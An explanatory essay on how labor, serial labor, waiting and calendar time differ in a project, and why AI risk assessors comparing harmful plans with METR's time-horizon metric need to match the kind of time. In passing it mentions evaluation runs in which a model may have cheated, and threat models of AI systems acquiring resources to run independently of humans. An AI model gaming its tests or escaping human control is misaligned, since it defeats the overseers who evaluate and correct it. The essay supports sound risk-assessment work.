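# Labor, elapsed time and calendar time in harmful tasks, and which of them an AI agent's time horizon measures

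## What are the different times a harmful task can take?

People who assess the risks of AI often describe a dangerous project by how long it takes. For example, they estimate how many hours a skilled person would need to break into a computer network, then ask whether an AI system could do the same work or speed it up. AI systems are also rated in hours. Researchers time people on a set of tasks and report how long a task a given system can manage. But a single project has several lengths, which can differ greatly, so the two figures are not necessarily comparable even though both are in hours.

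As a harmless example, suppose a dairy wants to count the live bacteria in its yogurt. Two technicians work side by side for 45 minutes, each spreading diluted yogurt on half of the plates. The plates sit in an incubator for 48 hours while the bacteria grow into visible colonies, and then one technician spends half an hour counting them. If the work starts at 3 p.m. on a Thursday, the colonies are ready on Saturday, but nobody comes in over the weekend, so the technician finishes the count at 9:30 a.m. on Monday. "Two hours", "two days" and "until Monday" are all correct answers to how long the test takes.

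| Time | What it counts | In the yogurt test |
|---|---|---|
| Labor (hands-on time) | The hours people spend actively working, added over everyone involved, in person-hours | 2 person-hours |
| Serial labor | The longest chain of active work that people must do in order, with all waiting left out | 1 hour 15 minutes: 45 minutes of plating, then the count |
| Waiting time | Time in which a step proceeds, or stalls, without anyone working on it | 48 hours in the incubator, then about 41 hours until Monday morning |
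| Serial wall-clock time | The shortest possible elapsed time when everything that can run in parallel does, with unavoidable waiting included | 49 hours 15 minutes |
| Calendar time | The time from start to finish, including nights, weekends, deliveries, approvals and idle periods | 90 hours 30 minutes, almost four days |

The calendar time here is about 45 times the labor, and nothing went wrong.

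Labor and elapsed time also differ in routine laboratory work. *Clinical Validation of the Onclarity Assay After Assay Migration* reports how long staff spent running an automated instrument for cervical cancer screening. Their first visit to the machine, to clean, load and unload it, took 39 minutes on average. They could then leave it for 7 hours and 2 minutes before a second visit of 19 minutes. So 58 minutes of labor kept the instrument running for an eight-hour shift, in which it can process 330 samples. The first 30 results came out after 4 hours and 15 minutes, which is another defensible answer to how long the test takes.

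The line between work and waiting is partly a convention. *A side-by-side comparison of the new VITEK MS PRIME*, which covers two machines that identify microbes, counts only the steps in which technicians are actively involved as hands-on time, and counts the time a coating needs to dry as part of the turnaround time. *Time-and-motion tool for the assessment of working time in tuberculosis laboratories* also counts any wait of up to 15 minutes as hands-on. That is reasonable for planning staff, since a person with ten minutes to spare can rarely start anything else, but it adds forty minutes of labor to a procedure with four ten-minute pauses. In *Total Laboratory Automation Versus Manual Processing in Urine Culture Inoculation and Interpretation*, "setup time" ends when the plates are ready for incubation, so it excludes both the growth and the reading of the result. Because the definitions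 differ, a figure quoted from any of these papers needs its definition alongside it.

### The causes of waiting

A faster worker shortens the labor in a project. What happens to the waiting depends on its cause.

Physical and biological processes are the hardest to speed up. Bacteria need two days in the incubator and concrete needs time to cure, however skilled the technician is. Extra staff could prepare more plates and get more results, but not sooner. Only a different method would shorten the wait, such as a test that doesn't require growing the bacteria.

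Waiting for machines is similar for the worker, but spending money can often reduce it. This waiting includes scans, long computations, the training runs that produce AI models, and the seven hours when the screening instrument needed no operator. Some laboratory studies, such as *Performance Evaluation of the Luminex Aries C. difficile Assay*, record this "automation time" separately from hands-on time. A second instrument or more processors may shorten it, but a computation gains little from more processors if each step needs the result of the one before.

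A task may also have to wait for other people to approve, reply or deliver something. In *Therapeutic turnaround times for common laboratory tests in a tertiary hospital*, research assistants in Kenya timed routine blood tests from the clinician's order until the clinician could access the result. This included time before the sample reached the laboratory and after the result was available, neither of which a faster analyst could shorten. A worker who no longer needs the other person can sometimes avoid such a wait, though. For example, someone who reads German does not have to wait for a translator.

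The remaining cause is rest, where people and software differ most. The 41 hours between Saturday afternoon and Monday morning were due to rest, not to the yogurt. An AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment) does not sleep or take weekends off, so this waiting disappears wherever an agent can do the work and no other step depends on office hours.

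Real projects mix these causes, and it can be hard to tell from outside which one dominates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives an example from its own work in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Testing a new model takes about 1,000 runs, which should finish in about a day. But the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time, because software breaks and staff restart the runs, some tasks need repair, and several people check the runs in which the model may have cheated. Some of that time is labor, and some is waiting for machines and colleagues. If the model worked ten times faster, the evaluation would finish at most a day sooner, unless the model also took over the repairs and the checking.

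### Why risk assessors convert harmful plans into human hours

The different times matter for AI because of the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed as a way to express what AI systems can do in human terms. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which a statistical model fitted to the agent's results predicts a stated chance of success, usually 50%. An agent built on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's tasks, most of which come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

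Agents have improved considerably since then. In May 2026, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) followed with an update in November. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and readers have often misinterpreted the original chart.

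Ratings of this kind give risk assessors a reason to measure harmful plans in human time as well. Assessors can't responsibly test an AI agent by letting it carry out a full real attack, but they can split the plan into steps, estimate how long each step would take a human expert, and compare those estimates with the length of tasks that agents complete. The comparison works only if both lengths measure the same kind of time.

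METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model of late 2025, applies this reasoning to two dangers: AI systems that speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, and AI systems that can acquire and defend the resources to run independently of humans. It did not cover deliberate misuse by people. Using aggressive assumptions, METR projected that the time horizon would reach about 13 and a half hours by April 2026, six months ahead. Most other projection methods gave less than 20 hours, which METR judged too short for either danger. METR also considered that agents able to solve hour-long programming problems still made disastrous mistakes when they had to stock a vending machine, and took this as a sign that test results overstate what agents can do in messier settings. The projection is now of historical interest, but the argument still compares the length of task that agents can manage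 with the length that the danger requires.

Thresholds for harm are sometimes stated as time horizons too. The forum post *The “Length” of “Horizons”* reports METR's suggestions that automating much of AI research may require a horizon of tens of hours, and that catastrophic harm to society may require a horizon of one month. In a note on the limitations of the measure, METR (2026) equates one month with 167 working hours. A calendar month has about 730 hours, so a reader who counts those instead would set the threshold more than four times too high.

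*ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Meta for designing AI agents, ranks agents by how long their tasks would take a competent person, in five tiers that run from less than a minute to more than a week. It counts only "active execution time" and leaves out passive waiting. Even so, one of its examples for the top tier is a humanoid robot that helps on a construction site "over several weeks", which most people would read as calendar weeks.

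Human time also doesn't fully describe how hard a step is. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) breaks attacks into phases and looks for bottlenecks among them, considering effort, knowledge and scalability as well as time. A step may take an expert ten minutes and still stop everyone who lacks the expert's knowledge. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* raises a more basic doubt about whether anyone could meaningfully describe the productivity of Isaac Newton or James Watt as the length of their horizons. These are fair objections to treating the horizon as a complete measure of ability. The two lengths still need matching units, though, because people will keep comparing them as long as developers and evaluators publish one of them.

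The comparison also depends on whose time an estimate refers to. *AgentTime* (2026) asked AI models how long a task would take and varied only the worker named in the question. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, estimated that a skilled human would take about four times as long as it would itself. For a second model, Sol, the ratio was about three. An assessor who asks a chatbot how long a plan takes without naming the worker may therefore get an estimate several times too large or too small, even before accounting for waiting time.

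*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses "time horizon" to mean the period over which an attacker pursues a harmful aim, including preparation. "Planning period" is a less confusing name, because this period is measured in calendar time and is unrelated to how an AI agent scores on a test.

A harmful plan can be measured by its total person-hours, its longest chain of work, its shortest possible duration or its span on the calendar. Which of these should be compared with an agent's time horizon?

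### How the wrong comparison misleads

An AI agent's time horizon measures human working time, so it shouldn't be compared with calendar time. For example, a fruit grower might want a program that predicts frost in one orchard. A programmer needs 40 hours to write and tune it, but the tuning has to wait until sensors have recorded twelve weeks of temperatures. The grower will naturally say that the project takes three months, but the figure to compare with the horizon is 40 hours.

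Now someone asks when an AI agent could do the programming, and starts from an agent with a horizon of 16 hours. At 167 working hours to the month, three months come to about 500 hours, 31 times the agent's horizon. The actual labor is only two and a half times the horizon. Horizons have been growing exponentially: Newsroom America gives a doubling every four months, and METR puts the long-run trend at one doubling every six to seven months. At the faster rate the agent reaches 500 hours in about 20 months and 40 hours in about five. At a rate of seven months per doubling, the dates are almost three years and nine months away. The wrong kind of time has therefore put the project between one and two years further off than it is. (These dates are rough, and a 50% chance of success is not dependable performance.)

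The same mistake can put projects in the wrong order. Suppose the programmer has a second job, converting an old video game to run on new machines, which takes 200 hours of steady work with no waiting, or five weeks at full time. The game takes far less calendar time than the frost program but five times as much labor, so AI agents would probably become able to do it later. Similarly, a harmful plan with long stretches of growing, curing or shipping can look safely beyond AI agents even when it requires little expert work.

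The opposite mistake is to read labor as if it were calendar time. An agent that can handle 40-hour programming tasks, and finishes them in perhaps a tenth of the time a person needs, still can't give the grower the forecast by this evening, because the sensors need twelve weeks. A tenfold speedup of the programming saves 36 hours out of more than 2,000, less than 2% of the total. When a harmful plan depends on physical steps, this mistake makes the harm look closer than it can be. The agent may be able to do all of the desk work, but the plan may still take three months because the agent's abilities don't shorten the time that materials take to grow, dry or arrive.

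## How can one list of steps give four different totals?

The four totals differ because each one includes different hours from the same list of steps. That list, with the hours each step takes and the order the steps have to come in, is enough to work out a project's labor, serial labor and serial wall-clock time. Calendar time also depends on when people work.

The list is easiest to handle as a graph. Each step is a point, and an arrow runs from one step to another if the second can't start until the first is complete. Every step has two numbers, its active hours and its waiting hours. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, introduced such diagrams to engineering project planning while looking for ways to use early computers at the chemical company DuPont. To build one, a planner asks which steps come immediately before and after each step, and which can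 go on at the same time. Kelley and Walker counted deliveries as steps too, because a later step may be unable to start until the goods arrive.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well baker's yeast grows on a new kind of sugar. The project has six steps, and each needs only one person.

| Step | Can start after | Active hours | Waiting hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Design the experiment | – | 6 | 0 |
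| B. Order materials | A | 1 | 120 (delivery) |
| C. Prepare equipment | A | 8 | 0 |
| D. Grow the yeast | B and C | 2 | 46 (growth) |
| E. Write analysis code | A | 10 | 0 |
| F. Measure and analyze | D and E | 5 | 0 |

### From the graph to the totals

Write *a* for the active hours of a step and *w* for its waiting hours. A path is a chain of steps that follows the arrows from the start of the project to the end. Then:

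- Labor = the sum of *a* over all steps (times the number of people, where several work on one step).
- Serial labor = the largest sum of *a* along any path.
- Serial wall-clock time = the largest sum of *a* + *w* along any path.

The yeast project takes 6 + 1 + 8 + 2 + 10 + 5 = 32 hours of labor. Finding the other two totals requires comparing only three paths.

| Path | Active hours only | Active and waiting hours |
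|---|---|---|
| A → B → D → F | 14 | 180 |
| A → C → D → F | 21 | 67 |
| A → E → F | 21 | 21 |

So serial labor is 21 hours and serial wall-clock time is 180 hours, or seven and a half days. The two figures come from different paths. The path that takes longest has the least work in it, but it includes both of the long waits. Planners call it the critical path. If a step on it runs a day late, the whole project finishes a day late.

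A big project has too many paths to list, and Kelley and Walker handled diagrams with up to 1,600 jobs. Their method works forward through the graph. A step's earliest finish time is its own *a* + *w* plus the latest finish time among the steps it depends on. Counting from the start of the project, A finishes at hour 6, C at hour 14, E at hour 16 and B at hour 127. D needs both B and C, so it can't start before hour 127, and it finishes at hour 175. F then finishes at hour 180. The same calculation with every *w* set to zero gives the 21 hours of serial labor.

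Steps off the critical path have slack, which planners call float. The equipment could be ready at hour 14, but nobody needs it until hour 127, so step C has 113 hours of float. The analysis code has 159 hours, so the researcher could put off writing it for most of a week without delaying the result.

### From wall-clock time to the calendar

Now suppose one researcher does everything, starting at 9:00 on a Monday and working from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays, without a lunch break. The design takes until 15:00 and the order until 16:00. Preparing the equipment and writing the code take until 10:00 on Thursday. The materials arrive at 16:00 on Saturday, 120 hours after the order, but the researcher isn't back until Monday. The yeast is set up by 11:00 that morning and finishes growing at 9:00 on Wednesday, and the measurements and analysis take until 14:00 that day. The whole task takes nine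 days and five hours, or 221 hours, from start to finish.

This total depends partly on the starting day. The project takes the same person 197 hours if they start on a Wednesday, but 245 if they start on a Friday, because the yeast is then ready on a Saturday. The labor is 32 hours in every case.

The US Government Accountability Office's *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015) gives a real example of how much the working pattern matters. A pilot program for transport workers' identity cards scheduled 259 of its 302 activities on a seven-day week with no holidays. Some of the pilot sites did operate every day, but the people installing the card readers or analyzing the data might not work weekends. In an earlier version of the schedule, several sites were due to finish sending in their test data on Christmas Day. A 60-day activity takes about two months on a seven-day week and about three months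 on a five-day week.

### Changing one thing at a time

The table below shows how a single change to the plan affects the yeast project. All figures are in hours, and the calendar column assumes a start at 9:00 on a Monday.

| Change | Labor | Serial wall-clock time | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 180 | 221 |
| A second worker with the same hours | 32 | 180 | 221 |
| Work at nights and weekends when needed | 32 | 180 | 180 |
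| A worker ten times as fast | 3.2 | 167.4 | 216.5 |
| Delivery in 24 hours | 32 | 84 | 101 |

Working nights and weekends saves 41 hours, the time the materials would otherwise sit unused between Saturday afternoon and Monday morning. It takes only six hours of overtime, two on Saturday to set up the yeast and four on Monday evening to finish the analysis. If the researcher comes in on Saturday but goes home at 17:00 on Monday, the project ends on Tuesday at 13:00 and the saving drops to 25 hours.

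Faster delivery shortens the serial wall-clock time the most, by more than half, although it doesn't change the amount of work. Working ten times as fast shortens that time by 7%.

### How much extra workers can help

The second worker saves no elapsed time because the delivery takes 120 hours, and one person can prepare the equipment and write the code in 18 hours of work during that time. If a colleague did one of the two jobs, both would still have to wait for the parcel. A second person would shorten the calendar time only by working when the first is away, such as on Saturday afternoon.

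Computer scientists have a general version of this result, because they face the same problem when they split a program among many processors. Blumofe and Leiserson, in *Scheduling Multithreaded Computations by Work Stealing*, describe a program as a graph of instructions, each of which takes one unit of time. The "work" is the total number of instructions. The critical-path length, which other authors call the "span", is the number of instructions on the longest path. With *p* processors, the running time can't be shorter than either of these:

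- work ÷ *p*, because *p* processors can execute at most *p* instructions at a time;
- the span, because the instructions on a path have to run one after another, however many processors there are.

A program's running time is at least the larger of two numbers, its instruction count divided by the number of processors and the length of its longest path. Blumofe and Leiserson's example program has 23 instructions and a longest path of 10. It takes 23 units of time on one processor, at least 12 on two, and at least 10 on three or more.

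The best possible time also has an upper limit. Blumofe and Leiserson credit early work by Brent and Graham with showing that some schedule always finishes within work ÷ *p* plus the span. They add that any "greedy" schedule, in which no processor is idle while an instruction is ready to run, meets this limit. Neither term can exceed the best possible time, so a greedy schedule takes at most twice as long as the best one.

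Labor corresponds to work, and serial labor corresponds to span. If the yeast project had no waiting, one person would need 32 hours. Two people would need at least 21 hours rather than 16, because the serial labor alone takes 21. If they finished each step before starting another, they would need 22 hours. To finish in 21, they would have to start preparing the equipment and writing the code as soon as the design was ready, which would leave nobody free to place the order. A third person would bring the time down to 21 hours, and a fourth would not reduce it further.

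When the waiting is included again, the limit for *p* workers is the larger of 32 ÷ *p* and 180 hours, so it is 180 hours for any number of workers.

These limits assume that workers are interchangeable and that no step is split between them, but a manager can often split a step too. In GAO's example, a job with 16 hours of work takes one person two days, two people one day, and one person working half time four days. But GAO warns that doubling the staff doesn't necessarily halve the time, and that complex jobs can take longer with more people because they spend more time coordinating. Extra staff don't shorten a step of fixed duration, such as testing a satellite in a vacuum chamber.

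A project may also have too few workers to achieve the serial wall-clock time. The formula ignores how many people are available, and Kelley and Walker acknowledged this weakness in their method. In one of their cases, the schedule needed 27 mechanics at once, but the project had eight. Spreading out the work to suit eight mechanics made the critical path about 20% longer. One person is enough for the yeast project, but a project with more parallel work might need a large team to reach its shortest time.

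### How much a faster worker can help

A worker who is ten times as fast cuts the labor from 32 hours to 3.2. Only 14 of the original 32 hours were on the critical path, and those fall to 1.4. The 166 hours of delivery and growth don't change, so the serial wall-clock time falls from 180 hours to 167.4.

With office hours, almost all of this small gain disappears. The materials arrive on Saturday morning rather than Saturday afternoon, which makes no difference to someone who comes back on Monday. The project ends at 9:30 on the second Wednesday rather than at 14:00. So the same worker reduces labor by 90%, the shortest possible duration by 7% and calendar time by 2%.

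The general formula is Amdahl's law. If a change makes some part of a process *s* times as fast, and that part used to take up a fraction *f* of the total time, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*).

It is named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967), he argued for improving single processors rather than relying on machines with many of them, because some parts of a computation can't run in parallel. If a program spends 75% of its time in one function, speeding up that function can make the program at most four times as fast, even if the function then takes no time. In the yeast project, *f* is 14 ÷ 180, or about 8%. A tenfold speedup of the work makes the project 1.075 times as fast, and an infinitely fast worker would only make it 1.084 times as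 fast.

Even these figures assume that every active hour speeds up, including the two spent setting up the yeast. Software that can design the experiment, order the materials and write the code but can't operate the equipment saves only 6.3 of the 180 hours. Writing the code takes more work than any other step, but doing it faster doesn't finish the project sooner.

The fraction *f* changes when the waits do, so shortening a wait can make a faster worker more useful. If the researcher could pick up the materials at once from a shop next door, the 120-hour delivery would disappear and the project would take at least 67 hours. That saves 113 hours rather than 120, because preparing the equipment would now take longer than getting the materials, which moves the critical path to A → C → D → F. Work accounts for 21 of the 67 hours. A worker ten times as fast would cut the total to 48.1 hours,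 a saving of 28%, compared with 7% when the materials have to be delivered.

It can be hard to guess which steps are critical. Kelley and Walker tested their method on the construction of a $10 million chemical plant. The company's usual schedulers had listed the deliveries they thought were critical, but the test team ignored the list and put all 156 design and delivery conditions into the graph. Only seven were critical, and three of those were missing from the schedulers' list. About 10% of the jobs were critical. The calculations suggested that speeding up only those jobs could finish the project two months earlier at no extra cost, and another two months earlier for a 1% increase in the direct costs that varied with the schedule. These savings are predictions, since the company didn't use the team's schedules to run the project, and Kelley and Walker were promoting their own method.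 Still, the three missing deliveries are a useful warning for anyone who tries to name the bottleneck in a plan without drawing the graph.

All of these calculations treat durations as certain, but steps can overrun or fail. If the yeast doesn't grow, a second attempt adds two hours of labor but 48 hours of elapsed time. The risk of delay also grows where paths meet, because the next step has to wait for the slowest path. In an example from GAO, two tests each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, so the chance that both do is only 36%.

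### What to write down

A person who wants to work out all four totals later has to record five things:

- The active hours of each step. These should be hours of actual work, not hours at the office. GAO estimates that people are productive for 60 to 80% of an eight-hour day, so 32 active hours could take five to almost seven working days rather than four.
- The waiting hours of each step, separately from the active ones, preferably with a note of the cause. "Materials: five days" could mean a week of work or one hour of paperwork and a parcel.
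- The dependencies, meaning which steps have to finish before each step can start. If a wait falls in the middle of a step and other work could go on during it, it's better to split the step in two.
- The head count, both for each step and for the project as a whole. GAO describes two painters who work two eight-hour days. The job lasts two days and takes 32 hours of effort, and without the head count a reader can't get from one to the other. The number of people available overall determines whether steps that could run in parallel actually do.
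- The working pattern: the starting day and time, the hours people work, and any weekends, holidays or closures. Kelley and Walker let the length of a job vary with the size of the crew and with whether it worked five, six or seven days a week. That is fine for planning one project, but a duration that already has these choices built into it is hard to convert for a worker who keeps different hours.

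Some of the totals can be calculated even if part of the record is missing. Labor requires only the active hours and the number of people on each step. But if the record doesn't show which steps depend on others, serial labor in the yeast project could be anywhere from 10 hours, if all the steps could run in parallel, to 32, if they all had to run in sequence, and serial wall-clock time anywhere from 121 to 198 hours.

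Working backward from calendar time to labor is much harder. Suppose a report gives only the start and end of the yeast project, Monday at 9:00 and Wednesday of the following week at 14:00. If the reader also knows that one person did it during office hours, the labor could be any amount up to 61 hours. If the reader doesn't know how many people took part, the labor has no upper limit.

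## Which of these times does an AI agent's time horizon correspond to?

A time horizon comes closest to serial labor. Thomas Kwa, first author of the paper that introduced the measure, describes it in METR's January 2026 note on its limitations as the amount of "serial human labor" that AI systems can replace with a 50% success rate. But METR didn't measure serial labor directly. It timed people working alone, and on most of the tasks those times don't separate labor from elapsed time.

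### How METR turns human times into a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks from three collections. Of these, 97 are software tasks from HCAST that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven are machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours. The other 66 are tasks that take only seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password.

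METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the HCAST tasks. The professionals worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the other participants. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR's own employees did the shortest tasks in a web app that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer, because the usual setup adds at least a few seconds to every measurement.

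The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. For two attempts, this is the square root of the product of their times. Times of two hours and eight hours therefore give a length of four hours, whereas the ordinary average would be five. The geometric mean keeps one very slow attempt from dominating the result. Kwa estimates that using ordinary averages would increase the task lengths by about 25%.

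Failed human attempts don't count toward a task's length. Kwa and colleagues argue that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models, such as boredom, interruptions or a payment scheme that rewarded them for giving up early and switching tasks. But leaving out the failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, especially the longer ones, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. When the researchers applied their method to the human participants, they got a time horizon of only about an hour and a half, which they consider artificially low, even though they had paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task.

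When no attempt at a task succeeded, METR uses an estimated time. *Think Fast* (2026), which reuses some of the HCAST tasks, describes these estimates as forecasts by the person who created the task. The 2025 paper used estimates for 21 tasks. These were based partly on less formal trial runs and on similar tasks with measured times.

AI agents then attempt every task several times, and the researchers fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task:

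*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* = *β* × log₂(*h* ÷ *t*).

Here *t* is the length of the task in human time, *h* is the agent's horizon and *β* is a slope. If the task is exactly as long as the horizon, *x* is zero and the predicted chance is 50%. The slope determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, it averages roughly 0.6 on these tasks. That means that the odds of failure (the chance of failure divided by the chance of success) rise by about 82% each time the length doubles. For an invented agent with a horizon of eight hours, the curve gives these predictions:

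| Length of task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 2 hours | 77% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |
| 48 hours | 17% |

The same agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 1.6 hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon. This fits Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

An agent with a predicted success rate of 50% can still succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR reports that on tasks close to a GPT-5 agent's horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the curve is more informative about a large group of tasks than about one particular step in a plan.

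### What the clock recorded

On its question-and-answer page, METR explains that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, not the time an AI agent spends on it, which is usually much shorter. METR also counts serial labor rather than total labor. If someone has to solve 1,000 separate math problems that take an hour each, the total labor is 1,000 person-hours, but METR treats this as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share the problems and finish in an hour. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

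Timing one person doesn't quite measure serial labor, though, because one person can't do parallel steps at the same time. Even without any waiting, a lone worker would take 32 hours to finish the yeast project, which has only 21 hours of serial labor. METR limits this problem by choosing tasks that people can't trivially split into independent pieces, but if a task is partly divisible, the measured time still includes all of its labor.

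For a project like this one, including waiting time matters more than choosing between labor and serial labor. If the curve above applied to the project, the invented agent would have a 23% chance of success at 32 hours (labor), 30% at 21 hours (serial labor) and 6% at 180 hours (serial wall-clock time, which includes waiting).

Elapsed time is also close to labor in most of METR's tasks. They don't involve other people or AI agents, and their surroundings rarely change unless the worker changes something, so nobody has to wait for a delivery, an approval or a colleague's reply. This makes the measurements cleaner, but the data may not be able to show which kind of time an agent's success depends on. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in average success between tasks. They would probably have got almost the same result with active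 hours instead of elapsed hours. To separate the effects of labor and elapsed time, researchers would need tasks that require the same amount of work but different amounts of waiting.

Waiting is most likely to matter in RE-Bench, because several of its tasks involve training AI models. In one, the participant turns GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, into a chatbot. In another, they predict the best settings for a large training run after experimenting with much smaller ones. While a model trains, the participant may be planning the next experiment or just waiting.

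Kwa and colleagues don't give a rule for whether the clock kept running during training runs or breaks in either HCAST or RE-Bench. They rate RE-Bench tasks at eight hours because participants had eight hours to get the best score they could. An AI agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours. The rating is therefore the time participants were allowed, rather than a measured completion time. The fixed limit suggests that training runs used up part of the eight hours, in which case the rating includes an unknown amount of waiting. Even if that's right, RE-Bench can't show whether waiting makes a task harder for AI agents, because all seven tasks have the same rating.

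Calendar time is easier to rule out. Some HCAST tasks are up to 30 hours long, and nobody would program for 30 hours without sleeping. The one-month mark of 167 working hours also leaves out nights and weekends. Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees start to become useful at about that point, so an AI system with that horizon might be able to learn a job as a new employee does.

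Measured human times are scarcest for long tasks, where labor and elapsed time are most likely to differ. Of the 228 tasks in the larger set that METR released in January 2026, 31 were eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. The other 26 lengths are estimates. An estimate of "two days" could mean 16 working hours or 48 hours on the clock, and readers would need a written convention to know which.

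### Two hours or forty-eight?

The yeast project has a step that takes two hours of handling followed by 46 hours of growth. To use the curve, an assessor has to decide whether this step counts as two hours or 48. The agent with the eight-hour horizon has a predicted success rate of 77% for a two-hour step and 17% for a 48-hour step.

Two hours is the better answer, because longer tasks seem to be harder mainly when they contain more work. David Rein, one of the researchers behind the measure, says in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that one intuition for what METR wants to capture is the number of actions a task requires, though he adds that this would be hard to define precisely. METR similarly suggests, also crediting the researcher Toby Ord, that a longer task may have more steps and that the agent has to succeed at all of them. The 46 hours in the incubator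 add very few actions, so they give the agent few more chances to make a mistake.

Tests in which AI models answer questions about videos give indirect evidence that a task can last much longer without becoming much harder. METR reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos of less than two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a modest decline for videos at least 15 times longer. METR also ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 3,000 questions from another video benchmark and found little or no relationship between its success and the length of the relevant footage. METR suspects that longer videos don't require more steps of reasoning. The comparison with an incubator is imperfect, since a model receives a video all at once and doesn't have to wait for it to finish.

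Other researchers who use human time explicitly exclude waiting. D'Oro and colleagues do so in the ADEPTS framework, as does *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a test by XLANG Lab and its collaborators of how well AI agents use desktop software and websites. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports a median task length of 1.6 hours of "active operation". Under either convention, the growth step would count as two hours.

Counting the growth makes the step 24 times longer. That error is also large compared with METR's error bars for an agent's horizon, which have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. How much it changes the predicted success depends on the curve. Ord points out that if an agent has to succeed at every one of a growing number of steps, its chance of success should fall exponentially with length, so that *p* = 2^(−*t* ÷ *h*). With this formula, the agent's chance would be 84% for a two-hour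 step and less than 2% for a 48-hour step.

The choice of curve also matters because assessors often divide a plan into steps. Suppose four two-hour steps have to succeed one after another. METR's curve gives the invented agent a 50% chance if the steps count as a single eight-hour task, but a 35% chance if they count as four separate tasks with independent 77% chances. Ord's formula gives 50% either way. METR's curve describes whole tasks, in which an agent can notice an early mistake and repair it, so multiplying its predictions for separate steps may be misleading. An assessor should at least say where one task ends and the next begins.

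### What the two-hour figure leaves out

A task with two hours of handling and 46 hours of yeast growth may still be harder than two hours of uninterrupted programming, partly because feedback comes late. A programmer often sees an error message within seconds of making a mistake, but a person who sets up the yeast badly may not find out until the 46 hours are over. Kwa and colleagues found that the agents they tested had trouble judging their own solutions without clear feedback, such as the results of an automatic test.

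The surroundings also change during the wait, since yeast keeps growing and the temperature may drift. Most of METR's tasks stay as the worker left them. If a person has to check the yeast every few hours, the time spent checking belongs in the active hours. But adding a few minutes for each check doesn't capture how hard it is to notice that something has gone wrong and decide what to do.

After the wait, the agent has to continue from where it stopped. This may be easier for an agent than for a person, because an agent can save a complete record of its work. But *OSWORLD 2.0*, by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, reports that agents lost details they had gathered early in a long task, and sometimes kept following old instructions after a new message had changed them. Those agents took hundreds of steps without a long break, so their mistakes don't show how a weekend of waiting would affect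 an agent's memory. METR's tasks don't test the effect of a long wait either.

Kwa and colleagues give a rough idea of how much such complications can matter. They rated their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make a task "messy", such as an environment that changes by itself, no easy way to start over, and no way to check the answer before the end. Among the HCAST tasks, each additional feature was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower than expected from the task's length.

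The growth step might have all three of these features. If that made it three points messier than a typical task, the predicted success rate would fall from 77% to about 53%. This is only an illustration, because the estimate comes from software tasks and from models released up to 2025, and no task had more than eight of the 16 features. But it's a more sensible correction than adding 46 hours to the step's length, because it reflects a problem that late feedback causes for agents. Counting the incubation as labor would make a step with 92 hours of growth look much harder than one with 46, even if the agent had to do the same things.

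### Whose labor the horizon counts

The number of hours also depends on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues took several problems from one of METR's software projects and compared how quickly the project's maintainers and outside contractors solved them. One problem took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before METR could use it. Overall, the maintainers were five to 18 times faster.

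The AI agents' success was more consistent with the contractors' times than with the maintainers'. For example, the maintainers needed less than five minutes to add simple comments to ten files, but the agents never fully succeeded in about 30 attempts. A five-minute task should have been easy for the better agents. The same work took a contractor 93 minutes, which makes the failures less surprising. Both groups attempted only four of the same problems, so the exact ratio between their times is uncertain.

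METR saw a similar gap on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from public software projects. Annotators had estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR gave contractors four of the problems estimated at less than 15 minutes, and the contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

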